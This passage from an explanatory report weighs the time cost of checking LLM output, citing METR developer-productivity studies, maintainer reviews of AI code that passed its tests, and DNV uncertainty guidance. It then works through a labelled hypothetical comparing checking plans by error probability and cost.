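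Similarity to the tested conditions in one respect may not make a model reliable in another. For instance, one of Tacke and colleagues' brain-tissue models fitted the shear measurements far better than the tension measurements, so an engineer who had anchored it only in shear would have had no warning of the worse fit in tension.

LLM answers don't come with limits of this kind. A user can ask for them, but the reply is more text from the same model, and someone still has to find the tests it refers to.

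### How long people spend checking

Few studies have timed people as they check LLM output in real work. One of the most detailed is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks on software they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

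The researchers used screen recordings to label what the programmers were doing about every ten seconds. On tasks with AI, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, or roughly 11 minutes of a two-hour task. Three quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code.

The 9% includes some time spent fixing code but excludes testing and debugging, which the researchers counted separately, so the total time spent on checks of all kinds was probably higher.

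The tools have improved a lot since then. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for programmers from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, though both estimates are also compatible with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do any tasks without AI. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent was running, which made their time hard to measure. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that Claude Code sped up seven METR staff by a factor of 1.5 to 13 on tasks where they used it. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit.

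If writing gets faster and checking doesn't, checking becomes a larger part of the job. Eleven minutes of checking is 9% of a two-hour task but more than a third of a 30-minute task.

Automatic tests save some of this time, but they don't replace a human reviewer. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told who had written them. After adjusting for how strictly the maintainers judged human-written changes, METR found that they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The maintainers didn't have their projects' usual automatic checks, but METR told them that the changes had passed a set of tests. They objected to the style of some changes, but others broke other code or didn't fix the original fault.

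The reviewers weren't fully reliable either. They approved only 68% of a set of human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

Fixing what a review finds takes time too. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), none of 15 changes written by an AI agent was ready to use. METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to fix one, and 26 minutes if it had passed the tests.

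Using an LLM can still save time overall when its output is checked. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, built a system that helps assessors write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the LLM writes anything, a program checks that the assessor has entered enough information. After the LLM has written the report, the program checks that dates, serial numbers and similar entries match the input exactly, and measures how close ordinary sentences are to the input in meaning. Reports took 30% less time to write. The checks caught over 83% of invented entries and 72% of invented statements, so an assessor still has to read the report.

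### Dividing up the checking time

*A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* is aimed at fields such as shipping and energy. It comes from DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. DNV advises users to weigh a method's accuracy against its complexity and the computing power it needs, and to consider how risky the application is. It also warns against mistaking consistent answers for reliable knowledge.

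Two of DNV's examples need very different checks. If someone asks an LLM for the 2025 emission standards for ships, and its training data end in 2023, looking up the current rules is enough to check the answer. If someone asks whether a particular pump is operating safely, the answer may depend on conditions that only an inspection can reveal.

The 100 outputs from the section on logic illustrate how long different plans would take. Twenty are wrong, and a consistency check finds 8 of them. Suppose a consistency check takes 3 minutes, an outside check takes 60, and neither makes mistakes. Suppose also that looking up only the written rules takes 10 minutes and finds the 7 remaining outputs that break a rule. These times are invented.

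| Plan | Total minutes | Wrong outputs left |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks only | 300 | 12 |
| Consistency checks, then a rule lookup for the 92 accepted | 1,220 | 5 |
| Consistency checks, then outside checks on 20 of the 92 at random | 1,500 | About 9 |
| Consistency checks, then outside checks on all 92 | 5,820 | 0 |
| Outside checks on all 100 | 6,000 | 0 |

Doing the consistency checks first saves only 180 minutes, or 3%, if every accepted output also gets an outside check. The 100 consistency checks take 300 minutes and avoid 8 outside checks, which would have taken 480. If they found fewer than 5 contradictions, they would take more time than they saved.

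The engineer can save much more time by accepting some risk. Running outside checks on only 20 of the 92 outputs cuts the total to 1,500 minutes but leaves 72 without one. On average, 12 × 72/92, or about 9, of those are wrong. Looking up the rules for all 92 takes less time and leaves only 5 wrong, because a short check on every output finds more errors here than a full check on a few.

Sometimes one lookup covers many outputs. If 30 of the 92 are beams that rely on the same deflection limit, the engineer needs to look it up in the code only once.

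The plans in the table treat all errors as equally bad. To take the consequences into account, let p be the chance that an accepted output is wrong, H the cost of using it if it is, and c the cost of an outside check. The check is worthwhile if

pH > c

Here p is 12/92 and c is 60 minutes, so the check is worthwhile only if H is more than 460 minutes. If a mistake would take an hour to fix, it's quicker to skip the check and fix the mistake later. If it would take two weeks, the check is clearly worth an hour. Where people could be killed, H is so large that the check is worthwhile even if p is very small.

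Suppose 20 of the 92 outputs concern the main beams, and an error in any of them would lead to 10,000 minutes of lost time, while an error in any of the other 72 would lead to 100. If the engineer picks 20 outputs at random for outside checks, the project will lose about 21,000 minutes on average to the remaining errors. If the engineer checks the 20 main-beam outputs instead, it will lose about 940. Both plans take the same 1,500 minutes and leave about 9 wrong outputs.

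It also makes sense to check outputs that are more likely to be wrong. Touchstone does this by sending an answer to a larger model when too few of the small models support it. But a rule based only on doubt would skip the check on a main beam if the models all agreed on the wrong limit. Multiplying the probability of an error, p, by its cost avoids this, as long as the engineer doesn't take agreement as proof that p is close to zero.

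Errors also take more time and money to fix later in a project. If an engineer finds the L/250 limit while the beam is still being designed, choosing a deeper section takes a few minutes. Once the beam is in place, the engineer may have to strengthen or remove it. The engineer should therefore look up the limit and survey the floor before anyone orders the steel.
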